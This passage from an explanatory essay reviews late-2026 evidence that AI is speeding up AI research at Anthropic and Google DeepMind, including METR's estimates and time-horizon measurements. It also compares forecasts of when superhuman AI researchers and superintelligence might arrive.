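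The extrapolation of 26.7 hours was probably too high, since METR later measured about the same horizon at a success rate of only 50%. Naam's figures also have problems, because some tasks at a company may be impossible for anyone, which would make AI look worse than it is, and Anthropic's models may be ahead of the others. But even a ratio of 33 is hard to explain entirely by these problems. Real work apparently includes a lot that METR's checkable tasks leave out, such as vague instructions and undocumented code.

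Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations had predicted. If that is right, shifting the forecasts later by a fixed amount won't correct them, because the gap between the predicted and actual horizons is widening.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The growth model depends on how much research AI does and how much that speeds up progress. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated in a post on the pace of AI development that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude did its 26% instantly and did not help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74, by Amdahl's law). The true effect could be larger, because people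 also use AI in the work they lead.

Asking employees how much AI helps them is not very informative. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of its questions, and earlier evidence that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

METR then sent its own staff to Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data from August to late October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

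METR based this partly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, scores had been rising only 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

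METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This share is the least certain part of the estimate, and outside readers can't check most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help its competitors.

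Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

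In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported. The two statements could both be true if AI became more useful within those few weeks, or if it contributes a lot to each model without making progress faster than before. The October report is stronger evidence because it included measurements.

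Google's case also shows that writing code is only part of doing research. If ideas or experiments limit progress, producing code ten times as fast may barely speed up research. Anthropic may have automated more of the other parts of research than Google has, or the two companies may be measuring different things.

### Two ways to extend the same trend

Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and other *AI 2027* forecasters took METR's report as a reason to expect superhuman AI much sooner. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast, the earliest of the group's, gave a 50% chance that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.

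They calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches a doubling of speed with 80% of the effect due to AI, since 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. They point out that this is much more impressive than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If thinking and experiments mattered equally, as in the earlier example, the employees' thinking would have to become about 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

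The speed-up surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They then tried several simple methods of predicting when AI would surpass human AI researchers, and most of the answers fell between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the versions of their main model that matched the new speed-up, the median prediction was February 2027.

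These methods are not independent, because most of them use the same recent trends. Their results also depend heavily on how someone extends those trends. Lifland and colleagues consider the possibility that AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May 2026, compared with 1.7 times in November. One could assume that the total pace keeps growing by the same factor, or that the part added by AI does:

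| | May 2026 | November 2026 | May 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total pace grows 1.42-fold every six months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| AI's added part grows 3.5-fold every six months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 9.6 | 31 |

*AI 2027* associates a superhuman AI researcher with progress 25 times as fast as before. AI reaches that point in autumn 2030 under the first method and in spring 2028 under the second. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which method is better, and both measurements are uncertain.

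Lifland and colleagues describe their analysis as preliminary and have not worked out why their earlier model failed. Naam would say they are still extrapolating from the wrong kind of measurement. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether AI is also improving twice as fast at the judgement that research requires.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. If AI that capable arrived before 2028, following a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the two would be less than a year apart. Lifland and colleagues also cite a simple model by Davidson in which reaching superintelligence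 takes about a year, provided that AI can cause an intelligence explosion through software alone.

Patel expects a somewhat slower process, with AI matching the best human AI researchers within a couple of years of November 2026 and the best experts in every field in 2030. The gap between these two milestones is roughly two years.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published later that month, Ege Erdil, a more sceptical AI researcher, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. Reed likewise expects superhuman AI to come from slow deployment across the economy, but gives no date.

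Most of these forecasts are about when something will happen, not how long the interval will last. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2040 and superhuman AI a month later, or human-level AI in 2027 followed by ten years of gradual progress. But people who expect human-level AI soon usually also expect a short interval, because they think automated research will cause both.

An AI that surpasses human AI researchers might still be poor at running a company or caring for a patient, so it would not necessarily be human-level in the sense used here. If Reed is right, AI could do research better than any person for years before it matched skilled people at everything, and the interval would begin only after those years.

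People could also deliberately change the length of the interval. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown in their forecast for 2027, but they recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause after human-level AI arrived would lengthen the interval, while an earlier pause would delay its start.
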